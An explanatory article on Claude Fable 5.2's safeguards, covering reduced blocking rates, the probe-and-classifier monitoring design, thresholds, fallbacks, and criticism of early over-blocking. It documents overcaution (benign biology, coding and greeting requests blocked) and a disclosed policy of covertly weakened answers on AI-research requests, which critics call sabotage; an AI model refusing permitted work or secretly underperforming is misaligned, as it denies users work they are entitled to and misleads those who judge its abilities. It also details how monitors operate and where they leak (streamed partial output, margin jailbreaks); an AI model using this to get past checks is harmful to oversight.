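# Fewer blocked requests in Claude Fable 5.2, and the strength of its safeguards

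## What did Anthropic say about blocked requests in Claude Fable 5.2?

Claude Fable 5.2 is a large language model, an AI system that reads and writes text and computer code. The American company Anthropic released it on 9 November 2026 as its most capable publicly available model for technical work. The skills that make Fable useful to programmers and scientists could also help someone break into computer systems or build a biological weapon, so Anthropic added safeguards. The most visible of these block certain requests, and in earlier versions they blocked many harmless ones too. Anthropic said that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests in early tests than the previous version, and that its safeguards were as strong as before.

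The Japanese news report *米アンソロピック、最上位AI「Fable 5.2」公開 料金2割下げ 攻撃用途は審査制の「Mythos」に* (日本時事新聞, 2026) gives the fuller figures. In trials on claude.ai (the website where people chat with Claude), in Claude Code (Anthropic's programming tool) and elsewhere, blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and about 40% in biology.

Anthropic compared Fable 5.2 with Fable 5.1, from September 2026, rather than with Fable 5, the line's first public model, which came out in June. The choice of baseline matters most for biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, an Anthropic post from August, describes retraining the biology filter to trigger for many fewer benign requests. If Fable 5.1 inherited that filter, as seems likely, the 40% fall in biology reported in November comes on top of an earlier one, and a user who gave up on Fable in June would notice a larger change than that figure suggests.

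Unlike a test on a fixed list of questions, a trial inside working products also depends on what people happen to ask. Most users of a chat website or a coding tool are not virologists, so the 55% is a better guide to the average user's experience than to that of a specialist who works all day in a sensitive field. The figure also covers blocks of every kind, whether they stopped a real attacker or a student, although 日本時事新聞 understandably introduced it as a drop in misfires.

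"As strong as before" could refer to a measurement, for instance that the old and new filters let through the same share of harmful test requests, or to a judgement that Anthropic's staff reached after looking at several tests together. Outsiders could in principle repeat a measurement, but they would have to trust the staff's judgement. "Safeguards" is also a broad term that covers the filters, the model's own safety training, the rules on who gets access and the monitoring afterwards, so a company could loosen one of these, tighten another and still describe the whole as equally strong.

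### One model, two releases

Claude is Anthropic's family of models. Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are the smaller and cheaper lines, and Anthropic recommends starting with Opus 5.5 for most everyday work. Fable is the tier above them and costs twice as much as Opus 5.5 for the same amount of text.

Claude Mythos also ranks above Opus, but it is the same underlying model as Fable, according to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable comes with "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards to guard against misuse", which allow the company to offer it to everyone. Organisations have to apply for Mythos. In *Claude Fable 5.2*, a cloud engineer's guide to the release for developers, Aleinikov (2026) also says that the two are configurations of one model and that nobody trained Mythos separately to be better. Anthropic's own scores support this.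 On a test of scientific research by AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its safeguards on and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%.

Accounts differ slightly on how much protection Mythos keeps. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, wrote that Mythos does not have Fable's cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card (the technical report Anthropic publishes with each major model), described Mythos's safeguards as more permissive, mainly in those two fields. Mowshowitz's description is probably more accurate, because Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, offers approved teams "adjusted safeguards", which suggests the limits are loosened rather than removed.

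Applicants go through either the Cyber Verification Program, for security teams, or the Life Sciences Verification Program, for biomedical researchers. According to 日本時事新聞, customers on Anthropic's business plans can also use Mythos 5.2 without verification, but only through Claude Security, a service that searches code for weaknesses.

### Why a public model has safeguards

Anthropic's stated reason is that the model's abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry are advanced enough for someone to misuse them in far-reaching cyberattacks or in building dangerous bioweapons. In one in-house cybersecurity test, Anthropic gave its models unpatched software containing 1,829 publicly known flaws and measured how many each model could find. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, against 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. This ability is useful for both defending and attacking a system. However, 日本時事新聞 also reported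 a note in which Anthropic said that, in a different in-house evaluation, the new model was roughly level with Opus 5.5 at identifying vulnerabilities.

In biology the evidence is more mixed. Mowshowitz quoted results from an exercise in which teams worked with Mythos 5.2 on several problems, including one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Of the 16 participants on that problem, 13 said they could not have finished it within 16 hours without the model. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model was poor at judging which ideas were new or which technical details mattered. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's second danger threshold for biology. Mowshowitz agreed, though he disputed other parts of the card.

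Since Fable is the same model, it has these abilities too, behind its safeguards. Even if those safeguards are "as strong as before", the risk may be higher. If a filter lets through the same small share of harmful requests as its predecessor, but the model has become better at finding flaws in software, each request that gets through may be more useful to an attacker.

### What Fable 5.2 still blocks

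The filters are classifiers, which are smaller automated systems that check whether a conversation falls into a category Anthropic wants to stop. When a classifier flags a request, it prevents Fable from answering, and this is the kind of block the 55% figure refers to. Usually a less capable Claude model then answers instead, which is called a fallback.

Fable 5.2 blocks fewer requests, but its classifiers still cover sensitive fields, including work that many security professionals and biologists do for a living. One example is penetration testing, which is breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find weak points before a criminal does.

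| Field | What Fable 5.2 still blocks | Which model answers instead, in most Claude applications | Fall in blocks since Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | High-risk activity such as penetration testing, writing code that exploits a flaw, and searching finished programs for vulnerabilities | Opus 4.8 | About 60% |
| Biology | Most biology at research level | Opus 5 | About 40% |

Fable has passed blocked requests to another model since its first public release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), a news report on the June launch, described how Fable 5 handed Opus 4.8 certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and model distillation (using one model's answers to train another). Anthropic could let Opus 4.8 reply because that model lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Blocked biology requests now go to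 the newer Opus 5, while blocked cybersecurity requests still go to an older model.

When a request is blocked in a Claude application, the user usually still gets a reply, but from a less capable model. The main benefit of halving the number of blocks is therefore that Fable itself answers more of the questions. This may make little difference in a short chat. However, Anthropic sells Fable for jobs that run for days and involve hundreds of subordinate AI agents, and switching to an older model partway through could spoil that work.

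Developers who build their own products on Fable reach the model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another, and Anthropic requires them to set up the fallback themselves. If they have not, no other model answers a blocked request, and the API returns a normal, successful response whose stated reason for stopping is "refusal". This can make the product seem broken, whereas someone whose request goes to a fallback model may notice only a slightly duller answer.

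### Blocks and refusals

Fable can also decline a request itself, without a classifier blocking it. Anthropic trains its models to decline some requests, and a reply in which Claude says it will not help is called a refusal. The model that was asked makes the decision and writes the reply, and no other model is involved.

The model's refusals and the classifiers' blocks do not always coincide. If someone asks for help harassing a former colleague, the model may well refuse, even though the request falls outside what the hacking and biology classifiers cover. If a student asks how a virus enters a cell, a cautious biology classifier might block the exchange before the model could answer, although the model would have done so.

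Anthropic reports refusals by the model separately from blocks by its classifiers. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 uses "over-refusal" for cases in which the model itself declines a benign prompt, and the system card for the 5.1 models also separates the model's over-refusal from classifier errors. However, Anthropic's API gives "refusal" as the reason when a classifier stops a request, and outside testers often record any unanswered question as a refusal, whichever mechanism was responsible. A "refusal rate" for Fable may therefore consist mostly of blocks, so comparing it with Anthropic's 55% figure depends on knowing which of the two it counts.

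The distinction also determines what carries over from Mythos to Fable. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic reasoned that the model's tendency to behave badly, including its willingness to go along with a user's misuse, would be similar to Mythos 5's because they were the same underlying model. The same reasoning should apply to refusals, which come from training that both releases share, but it cannot apply to blocks, because the classifiers are what differ between the releases.

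In the 5.1 system card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 cooperated with human misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did, and more readily accepted claims of authorisation that it could not check. This helps to explain why Anthropic does not rely on refusals alone. A user who says "I have permission to test this network" may be telling the truth, and a helpful model has some reason to believe it. A classifier that blocks penetration testing on Fable for everyone does not depend on whether such claims are true, but it also blocks people who do have permission.

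### Two ways for a classifier to be wrong

A classifier makes a false positive when it blocks a request it was not meant to block, and a false negative when it lets through a request it was meant to block. Its miss rate is the share of requests it was meant to block that it lets through.

Under these definitions, a blocked request is a false positive only if Anthropic had not meant the classifier to block it, and Anthropic means to block much that is harmless. Much of biology is dual use, meaning that the same experiment can help make a vaccine or a weapon. In the August post, Anthropic illustrated the biology classifier with a diagram in which a boundary separates allowed content from blocked content. Clearly harmful requests and dual-use requests both lie on the blocked side. Anthropic also keeps a safety margin of probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose so that fewer dangerous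 ones get through.

Fable can thus block a vaccine researcher's harmless question about a dangerous virus, and Anthropic may regard the block as correct while the researcher sees it as over-blocking. Verification for Mythos exists largely for people in this position. Blocks can therefore fall for two different reasons. The classifier may have become better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, or Anthropic may have moved the boundary to allow requests it used to block. The 55% figure on its own is consistent with either reason or a mixture of both.

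False positives are easier to count than false negatives because the people affected notice and complain. Someone who gets help with an attack has every reason to keep quiet, and Anthropic's count of blocks is just one lower. Later monitoring may catch some of these cases, and by default Anthropic requires that data from Fable be kept for 30 days for that purpose. But a trial on claude.ai that records how often the classifiers step in doesn't measure how often they fail to step in when they should. To estimate that, testers need to send requests they already know to be harmful to both the old and new classifiers.

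## How does a request to Fable come to be blocked?

Every request to Fable goes through automated screening while the model works on it. According to the Fable 5 system card, the cybersecurity part of this screening has two stages. A small detector, called a probe, checks all traffic, and a separate AI model then examines whatever the probe flags. If the conversation passes, Fable answers as normal. If it fails, Fable stops and another Claude model usually takes over.

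The system card dates from June 2026, and Anthropic has since retrained its classifiers, so some details may differ in Fable 5.2. Biology has its own classifier, for which Anthropic has mainly explained how it wrote the rules.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

A language model converts the text it reads into long lists of numbers, then transforms them through many layers of calculation before it replies. The intermediate numbers are called the model's internal activations. They reflect what the text is about, so a conversation about breaking into a server produces a different pattern of activations than one about gardening. A probe is a small formula trained to recognise such a pattern. In its simplest form, it multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and flags the text if the total exceeds a set value.

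The probe adds little computation because it uses activations that Fable has to compute anyway to answer. The second-stage classifier is itself a language model and has to read the conversation separately. If Anthropic ran it on everything, most of that reading would be wasted, since Anthropic's early data in June showed that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback.

Suppose, for illustration, that the classifier uses 100 units of compute per conversation, the probe uses 1, and the probe flags one conversation in ten. Running the classifier on 1,000 conversations would use 100,000 units. Running the probe on all 1,000 and the classifier on only the 100 it flags would use 11,000 units (1,000 for the probe and 10,000 for the classifier), about a ninth as much. The saving shrinks as the probe flags a larger share of conversations.

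The classifier checks only conversations that the probe flags, so the system can't catch anything the probe misses. The designers therefore have a reason to make the probe oversensitive and rely on the classifier to clear false alarms. But according to Anthropic, the decision to block depends on both the classifier's result and the probe's, so a strong result from the probe may lead to a block in a borderline case.

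A probe also works only on the model it was trained for, because another model's activations follow different patterns. When Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a copy of the safeguards running on Opus 4.8, it could reuse the classifier but had to train a new probe on the same data. A new version of Fable presumably needs a new probe too. If so, Anthropic could not move the whole system from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 and assume it was still as strong.

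### Reading both the prompt and the answer

Anthropic's late-June post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the classifiers act both when a user asks for a potentially harmful task and when the model produces potentially harmful output. A block can therefore occur before Fable writes anything or partway through a reply.

This follows a design that Anthropic calls constitutional classifiers. In the original version, which its researchers published as *Constitutional Classifiers* in 2025, one classifier checked the user's prompt and another checked the model's answer as the model wrote it. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new version that checked the answer together with the prompt, and used a first check that took little compute to decide which exchanges needed a closer look. Reading the two together helps because either can look harmless alone. For example, a list of quantities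 and temperatures may look like a cooking recipe unless it is read with the question it answers.

In long jobs, where Fable works through many steps with little supervision, the block may come late. In ExploitBench, one of the tests in Anthropic's system card, a model tries to attack 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. Those first turns may have been mostly preparation, since Anthropic reported at launch that the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on its offensive cybersecurity tests.

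10a Labs, an outside company, spent about 20 hours trying to get help with ransomware (software that locks a victim's files for ransom) past the classifiers, and failed. The testers found that the classifiers reacted not only to risky keywords but also to the broader pattern of an attack, once enough pieces of it had appeared together. A system like this can allow a single innocent-looking step and still block the full sequence, but it may also block a harmless project with the same pattern.

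### From written rules to a trained classifier

A constitutional classifier starts from a constitution, a document that sets out in ordinary language what the classifier should block and allow. This constitution is separate from the one that describes how Claude should behave.

In the 2025 design, Anthropic's researchers gave the rules to a language model and had it write many example prompts and answers, some forbidden and some permitted. They then varied the examples, for instance by translating them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and trained the classifier on the labelled examples until it could sort new ones correctly.

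This method lets the developers start training without waiting for thousands of real users to ask about weapons. They can also move the boundary by editing the rules, generating new examples and training again. Anthropic did this for biology in the summer of 2026, when it also asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the new rules.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic started instead with exchanges that broke its rules and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it was most worried about. It then ran automated red-teamers (AI systems set up to defeat the safeguards) and added their attacks to the training data over several rounds. It also gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because these would let someone cause harm on a large scale.

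The choice of examples affects harmless users too. If the training data contain many attacks but few harmless conversations that resemble them, the classifier has few examples from which to learn the difference. Many programmers also use Fable for long agentic tasks that are legitimate. The permitted examples are therefore as important as the forbidden ones, and when Anthropic rewrote the biology rules, it described the benign uses in detail.

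### The threshold and the safety margin

A trained classifier of this kind normally produces a score that reflects how likely the conversation is to belong to a forbidden category. The developers choose a threshold, and the classifier fires when the score is above it.

Suppose 1,000 harmless requests and 10 harmful ones arrive. With a high threshold, the classifier blocks 7 of the harmful requests and 5 of the harmless ones. If the developers lower the threshold, it blocks 9 of the harmful requests but also 60 of the harmless ones. The lower threshold therefore stops two more harmful requests but blocks 55 more harmless ones. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much damage each attacker could do, and Anthropic thinks that with Fable the damage could be very large.

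Anthropic illustrated its own choice with a diagram in which cybersecurity requests run from benign, through ambiguous, to harmful. An ambiguous request, such as one to find weaknesses in a program, clearly concerns cybersecurity but could be defensive. A harmful one might ask for a chain of exploits, which are pieces of code that take advantage of such weaknesses. The classifier blocks both kinds, along with some benign requests, which make up the safety margin. In the diagram, the boundary for blocking lies slightly inside the benign region for earlier models and much further inside it for Fable 5, so Fable 5 has a wider safety margin.

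Developers can widen the margin by lowering the threshold or by labeling borderline harmless examples as forbidden when they train the classifier. The diagram is compatible with both methods. Shrinking the margin later is quicker if they used the threshold, which they can change in moments, whereas changing the labels means retraining the classifier.

The margin also acts as a buffer against jailbreaks. A trick that gets slightly past the boundary usually unblocks only requests that were probably harmless anyway, and it would have to get much further to unblock anything dangerous. Anthropic considers all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June to be of this minor kind. This is a reasonable argument for a wide margin, but it implies that narrowing the margin removes some of the buffer unless the classifier also becomes more accurate.

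Anthropic uses the term "false positive" slightly inconsistently. It often applies the term to harmless requests caught in the margin, even though it sets that margin on purpose. The system card for Fable 5.1, however, distinguishes these requests from false positives. The meaning of a reported fall in false positives therefore depends on which sense Anthropic is using.

### Four groups of cybersecurity work

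Fable 5 was suspended in June and returned to service in July. Anthropic then published a detailed list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block. The list sorts cybersecurity work into four groups.

| Group | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware; moving stolen data off a victim's devices; sabotaging power or water systems | Block everything |
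| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; developing exploits; finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until there are better ways to limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools already find; testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as part of the safety margin |
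| Benign use | Debugging; installing security updates; taking malicious software apart to see how it works | Allow, though the safety margin catches some |

Anthropic puts an activity in the prohibited group if it helps attackers far more than defenders. It concedes that defenders regularly use some of these techniques, such as ways of avoiding detection, but prohibits them because they are so harmful and so common in real attacks.

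Blocking high-risk dual use is harder to justify, because it is the everyday work of many security professionals. A penetration test is meant to look like an attack, and a classifier can't check whether the tester has permission. The Fable 5 system card recommended Opus 4.8 for these uses, with access through the Cyber Verification Program.

Searching for vulnerabilities falls into both dual-use groups. Anthropic wants defenders to be able to look for flaws, and it argues that finding and responsibly reporting them does more good than harm. So it tries to block only "high-uplift" searches, which would find flaws that other widely available models can't. This is a sensible aim, but the rule is hard for a classifier to apply because nobody may know how well hidden a flaw is until the search has finished. The threshold also changes whenever a competitor releases a better model, so a search that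 counted as high-risk in July could reasonably count as low-risk by December.

The classifiers are least predictable in this area. ALICE, another company that tested them before launch, could not complete any of the prohibited tasks it was given, but Anthropic reported that its testers saw marginal dual-use cases blocked inconsistently.

Some activities that sound like cybersecurity fall outside all four groups. Anthropic's examples include online fraud, cheating in games, automated purchasing and cryptocurrency theft. Separate classifiers block some of these, and others are not considered harmful.

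### Three requests about one program

Suppose a programmer maintains a small open-source program that opens image files, and asks Fable for help with it in three separate conversations.

In one conversation, the programmer reports that the program crashes when an image has an unusually long title, and asks Fable to fix the code. Fable should answer because this is debugging, and even if the crash is a security risk, the benign group includes fixing flaws that someone has already identified. In July, Fable might not always have answered, because the classifier that Anthropic introduced with Fable 5's return flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, as Anthropic acknowledged at the time.

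In another, the programmer asks Fable to read the whole program and list any other security weaknesses. The purpose is probably defensive, but the program is open source, so an attacker could send the same request. If the weaknesses are ordinary ones that existing tools would find, the request is low-risk dual use, and Fable may answer it or the classifier may block it because of the safety margin. If finding them takes the skill of a top security expert, the request belongs in the high-risk group and the classifier should block it.

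In the remaining conversation, the programmer wants to convince colleagues that the long-title crash is serious, and asks for an image file that uses the crash to take control of any computer that opens the file. This is exploit development, so the classifier should block it even though the programmer wrote the software and means no harm. A request for a file that also encrypted the victim's documents for ransom would fall into the prohibited group, but the immediate result for a Fable user would be the same.

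A request to repair a flaw and a request to exploit it concern the same code, so a filter that looked only for technical vocabulary would have trouble telling them apart. The filter has to identify what the user wants to do with the flaw, which is one reason the second stage is a language model rather than a list of forbidden terms.

### The boundary in biology

The biology classifier blocks dual-use research as a whole, including virology, toxicology and molecular design. It is stricter than the cybersecurity classifier, for which Anthropic tries to separate high-risk from low-risk dual use and to allow much of the low-risk work.

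When Fable 5 launched in June, it blocked almost all biology requests. Since the August update, Anthropic has aimed to let Fable answer everyday questions about health and education, such as what a laboratory result means or what might cause a symptom. It has also aimed to give doctors and nurses more help with clinical tasks. But Anthropic said Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

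Anthropic gives the development of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, as an example of dual-use work. To develop it, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request for help with similar work could come from a pharmaceutical company or from someone who wants a poison, and people with bad intentions and enough training can disguise their work as ordinary research.

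Anthropic (2026) explained that it had deployed narrower classifiers against chemical and biological weapons with all its recent leading models, and that it added Fable's broad classifiers on top of these. Requests about weapons are therefore still guarded even if the broad classifiers block less of general biology.

### What the user sees in the app

In the Claude apps and on the website, the request goes to an Opus model automatically, and the user sees a notice naming that model. The user doesn't have to rephrase or resend the request.

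A request may still go unanswered after a handover. Opus 4.8, which receives the cybersecurity requests, has its own safeguards, though they are looser than Fable's, and it can also refuse. Someone who asks for ransomware will probably get nothing useful from either model, but a student whose harmless question fell into the safety margin will probably get a good answer from Opus.

The classifiers still greatly limit what Fable can do in the fields they cover. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, they fired so consistently that Fable 5 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8, and Anthropic didn't publish separate results for it. A security professional who pays for Fable could have much of their work done by another model.

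### What a developer receives through the API

A blocked request still returns a successful response, so software that checks only for errors will miss the block. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a developer guide covering models up to Fable 5.1, recommends logging blocks separately.

The response usually also includes a category. The categories include cybersecurity, biology, the development of competing AI models, attempts to make the model reveal its internal reasoning, and other harms. According to Anthropic's guide to fallback billing, the category shows which classifier blocked the request. An outside tester who records the category can therefore distinguish most blocks from the model's own refusals, although the field is sometimes empty.

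If a classifier blocks an answer partway through, Anthropic tells developers to discard the incomplete text. But if the API was streaming the answer, that text has already left Anthropic's servers, and an attacker could keep it. A classifier's strength therefore depends partly on how quickly it reacts to harmful output.

Developers who want a fallback can let Anthropic choose the model according to the category, or name up to three models to try in order. Only a block triggers the fallback. If Fable is overloaded, the developer gets an error, and if the fallback model is overloaded, the developer gets the original refusal. The setting does not carry over to calls that an agent's tools make to other models, so a developer who sets up the fallback only for the main agent in a job with hundreds of subordinate agents could find that some of them have silently returned nothing.

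When a request is blocked before Fable has written anything, Anthropic charges for it in biology but not in cybersecurity. It charges to discourage large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards, but only in categories where it had measured low volumes of false positives as of September 2026. This suggests that noticeable numbers of harmless cybersecurity requests were still being blocked then. But the low volume in biology may be due partly to how few developers send biology requests, not only to accurate blocking.

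Once a conversation has fallen back, the API sends later requests in that conversation straight to the model that answered, for about an hour. This avoids repeated attempts that would probably fail, but it means the order of requests can affect which model answers. If the programmer with the image viewer asked for the exploit first and then for the simple repair in the same conversation, Opus 4.8 could do the repair, although Fable would have been allowed to do it. No classifier blocks that later request, so a count of blocks alone can understate how many requests Fable didn't answer.

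## Why did earlier Fable models block so many harmless requests?

Anthropic blocked many of these requests on purpose. When it released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its classifiers blocked almost every biology question and a wide range of cybersecurity requests, because the company wanted to launch before it had made the classifiers precise. Three weeks later, after the US government intervened, Anthropic added a classifier that also interrupted ordinary programming. Some blocks were mistakes, but these two decisions caused much of the over-blocking that Anthropic later set out to reduce.

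### A strict launch

The June announcement, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, called the safeguards "stricter than would be ideal" and reported that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic executive Dianne Penn said in Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) that some benign requests might be blocked at first and that the company was already working on improvements.

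A session with ten blocks counts the same in this figure as a session with one. Like the later 55%, it is also an average over all users, so it can be low even if Fable is useless to one group. This is roughly what happened to biologists. If 3 sessions in every 100 concerned biology and the classifiers stopped all of them, the average would be only 3%.

Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic said it no longer trusted that approach because it was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with very risky research, and because its models had become better at real scientific tasks. One example was a test on adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into cells. The models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Mythos-class models did this better than specialised protein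 models, although Anthropic had not trained them for it. Someone designing a dangerous virus could use the same skill. The evidence is indirect because, as Anthropic pointed out, shell assembly is the easiest viral trait to predict in this setting.

This explains why Anthropic wanted to cover more than weapons. Fable also couldn't answer a schoolchild's question about cells, because a more precise classifier would have taken longer to build. A classifier needs careful rules and many examples to separate a lesson on viruses from research on them, and blocking the whole subject is much easier. Anthropic wrote in August that holding Fable back until the classifiers were better would have delayed its release by "weeks or months". The retrained biology classifier arrived 59 days after the launch, which fits that estimate, although Fable was offline for almost three weeks of that time.

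Biologists were little worse off with the strict launch than they would have been with a delay. They got answers from Opus 4.8, which they would have been using anyway, while programmers and analysts got a better model. The argument for the strict launch is less convincing when it is compared with other options Anthropic had, such as giving biologists verified access on the first day. At launch, Anthropic planned to offer such access, but only to a small number of researchers and only in the following weeks.

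### A test with 120 exam questions

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small independent study, shows the early blocking more clearly than the session average does. The testers took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exam questions for language models. They sent each question to Fable 5 separately through Claude Code and asked for only the letter of the answer. A program recorded whether each request returned an answer or a usage-policy error, so nobody had to decide what counted as a block.

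Fable 5 blocked 43 of the 120 questions, or 36%. As a control, the testers sent the same questions to Opus 4.8 in the same way. It answered all of them, so it is very unlikely that the test software or the wording of the questions caused the errors.

| Subject | Why the testers included it | Questions Fable 5 blocked |
|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics | No plausible danger | 0 of 15 |
| Philosophy | No plausible danger | 0 of 15 |
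| Econometrics | No plausible danger | 0 of 15 |
| High-school biology | Ordinary coursework close to a sensitive field | 15 of 15 |
| College chemistry | Ordinary coursework close to a sensitive field | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | Ordinary coursework close to a sensitive field | 8 of 15 |
| Virology | A field where they expected blocks | 11 of 15 |
| Computer security | A field where they expected blocks | 0 of 15 |

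Some of the blocked questions had answers that would not help anyone make a weapon. One was about natural selection in a population of giraffes. Others were about which senses detect chemicals, and how long the body takes to replace an energy store in the muscles after hard exercise.

The overall block rate of 36% depends heavily on which subjects the testers chose, since more philosophy questions would have lowered it and more biology questions would have raised it. Fable 5 blocked 32 of the 45 questions in the three coursework subjects, or 71%, which is more informative than the overall rate.

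The testers called the result a misfire and thought it strange that Fable blocked high-school biology more often than virology. But Anthropic had announced that most biology and chemistry requests would go to Opus 4.8. Under that policy, the blocked giraffe question was over-blocking but not a false positive, and the four virology questions that got through look more like errors. With only 15 questions per subject, the difference between high-school biology and virology could also be due to chance.

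The computer security result is consistent with a classifier that flags attempts to do something, such as write an exploit, and ignores textbook knowledge. The testers considered this explanation, and also that the cybersecurity classifier might have been more accurate. The fifteen exam questions can't show which explanation is right, because none of them asked the model to do any security work.

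The study is also limited because it tested the classifiers at one moment, and Anthropic can change them without changing the model, as the testers warned. Exam questions are shorter and tidier than most of what people ask. Blocked questions in this test returned an error with no fallback answer, so the results measure how often Fable was unavailable but not how well the chat website would have served its users.

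*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collected results from professional testers who ran into the same problem on a larger scale. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, found that Fable fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for AI agents, the figure was about 35%. Vals AI, another testing company, reported that Fable blocked nearly all the company's biology and cybersecurity questions.

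Vals AI also calculated its scores twice, first accepting the fallback model's answers and then counting every blocked question as a failure. Fable's overall score barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank fell from second to 94th. A customer with a general mix of work might therefore hardly have noticed the blocks, while a scientist would have received well over a third of the correct answers from another model.

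### "Hello", "cancer" and a genomics program

Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, collected complaints the day after the launch. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, had reported that Fable switched to Opus 4.8 at the start of nearly every session, including one in which Famulare had typed only "hello!".

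Text sent along with the greeting, rather than the greeting itself, probably caused the block. According to Hyrax (2026), a software company's account of the episode, Famulare concluded that the classifier was reacting to the standing instructions, tool descriptions and other text that Claude Code attaches to every request. The standard version of that text can't have been enough by itself, because the 120-question test also ran through Claude Code and all 45 questions in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics got through. Something particular to Famulare's account or tools may also have contributed. A user in that position could not have avoided the block by rewording the message.

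Other cases involved the subject of the request. One user could not get Fable to edit the résumé of an application security architect. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz complained that the word "cancer" alone set off the biology safeguards. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* described a downgrade after the question "What is protein?", although Fable answered it normally by the time the article appeared. Anthropic may have adjusted the classifier in between.

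*Fable is not a useful model* (Patro, 2026) describes a more complicated case. Patro maintains salmon, a widely used program that estimates how active genes are from RNA sequencing data, and wanted to rewrite it in the programming language Rust. Opus models had already helped with several similar conversions. Patro wrote a detailed plan with instructions for testing and submitted it to Fable, which flagged it immediately and offered to pass it to Opus 4.8. The task was to rewrite existing software, but the plan presumably contained a lot of biological vocabulary, so a classifier built to stop nearly all biology would probably have flagged it.

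Complaints like these don't measure how common over-blocking was, because people rarely post about requests that worked. But they show that it extended well beyond professional biology, since it affected a job application and a software conversion, and neither person was asking for scientific advice.

### Arguments for and against broad blocks

Several outside writers accepted at least part of Anthropic's reasoning. Understanding AI called its caution understandable, since Fable without safeguards would have the same hacking abilities as Mythos, which Anthropic had been unwilling to release publicly. Even the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, among the harshest critics of the launch, treated early false positives as normal for a new system and as Anthropic's own business decision in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*. Lambert was more troubled that a company could make its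 product so obviously worse for users and still lead the market, and took this as a sign of how concentrated power in AI had become.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, described the safeguards as "a little too trigger-happy for launch" and hoped the company could tune them over time. As his comment shows, people at Anthropic as well as its critics thought the classifiers blocked too much. They disagreed about whether that was acceptable for a while.

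In a post that Reece (2026) quoted, Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis, called it "deeply wrong" to restrict harmless research and to use filters so sensitive that they often blocked medical questions. He objected partly because he thought it unfair for Anthropic to build its models on research that others had published openly and then limit what other researchers could do with those models.

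Cremieux, in *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, worried more about the regulation that might follow. If a leading company says its model is too dangerous to discuss biology, regulators may require the same limits of every model. People would then be unable to ask any advanced model about their health or coursework, and AI could contribute much less to discovering new treatments. Cremieux also feared harsh rules on existing biotechnology.

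This is a reasonable worry, because a company can remove a temporary limit much more easily than a legislature can. But it depends on a prediction about regulators, and Anthropic had said from the start that it meant to narrow the blocks. The defence of broad blocks also has a weakness, because nobody can observe an attack that was prevented, whereas users see harmless requests blocked every day. Anthropic can reasonably argue that one catastrophe would outweigh a great many frustrated students, but that argument is strongest for requests that might contribute to one. Whether blocking the giraffe question was justified depends on how long Anthropic needed to build a better classifier.

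### The hidden limits on AI research

Users were supposed to be notified when the biology and cybersecurity classifiers intervened. A paragraph in Fable 5's 319-page system card disclosed another safeguard that would work without notifying them. If Fable detected a request related to building the most advanced AI models, such as work on the infrastructure for training them, it would still reply, but with a deliberately weakened answer.

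According to Claburn, the system card listed several ways Anthropic could do this: altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations while it worked, or applying a small piece of extra training that changed how it answered. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Despite the small numbers, the policy drew fierce criticism. Lambert called it "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own AI research while undermining everyone else's, and that this would increase the imbalance of power. Another objection was that a researcher who got a poor answer could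 not know whether Fable was bad at the task or holding back, so any test of its abilities in this area would be unreliable.

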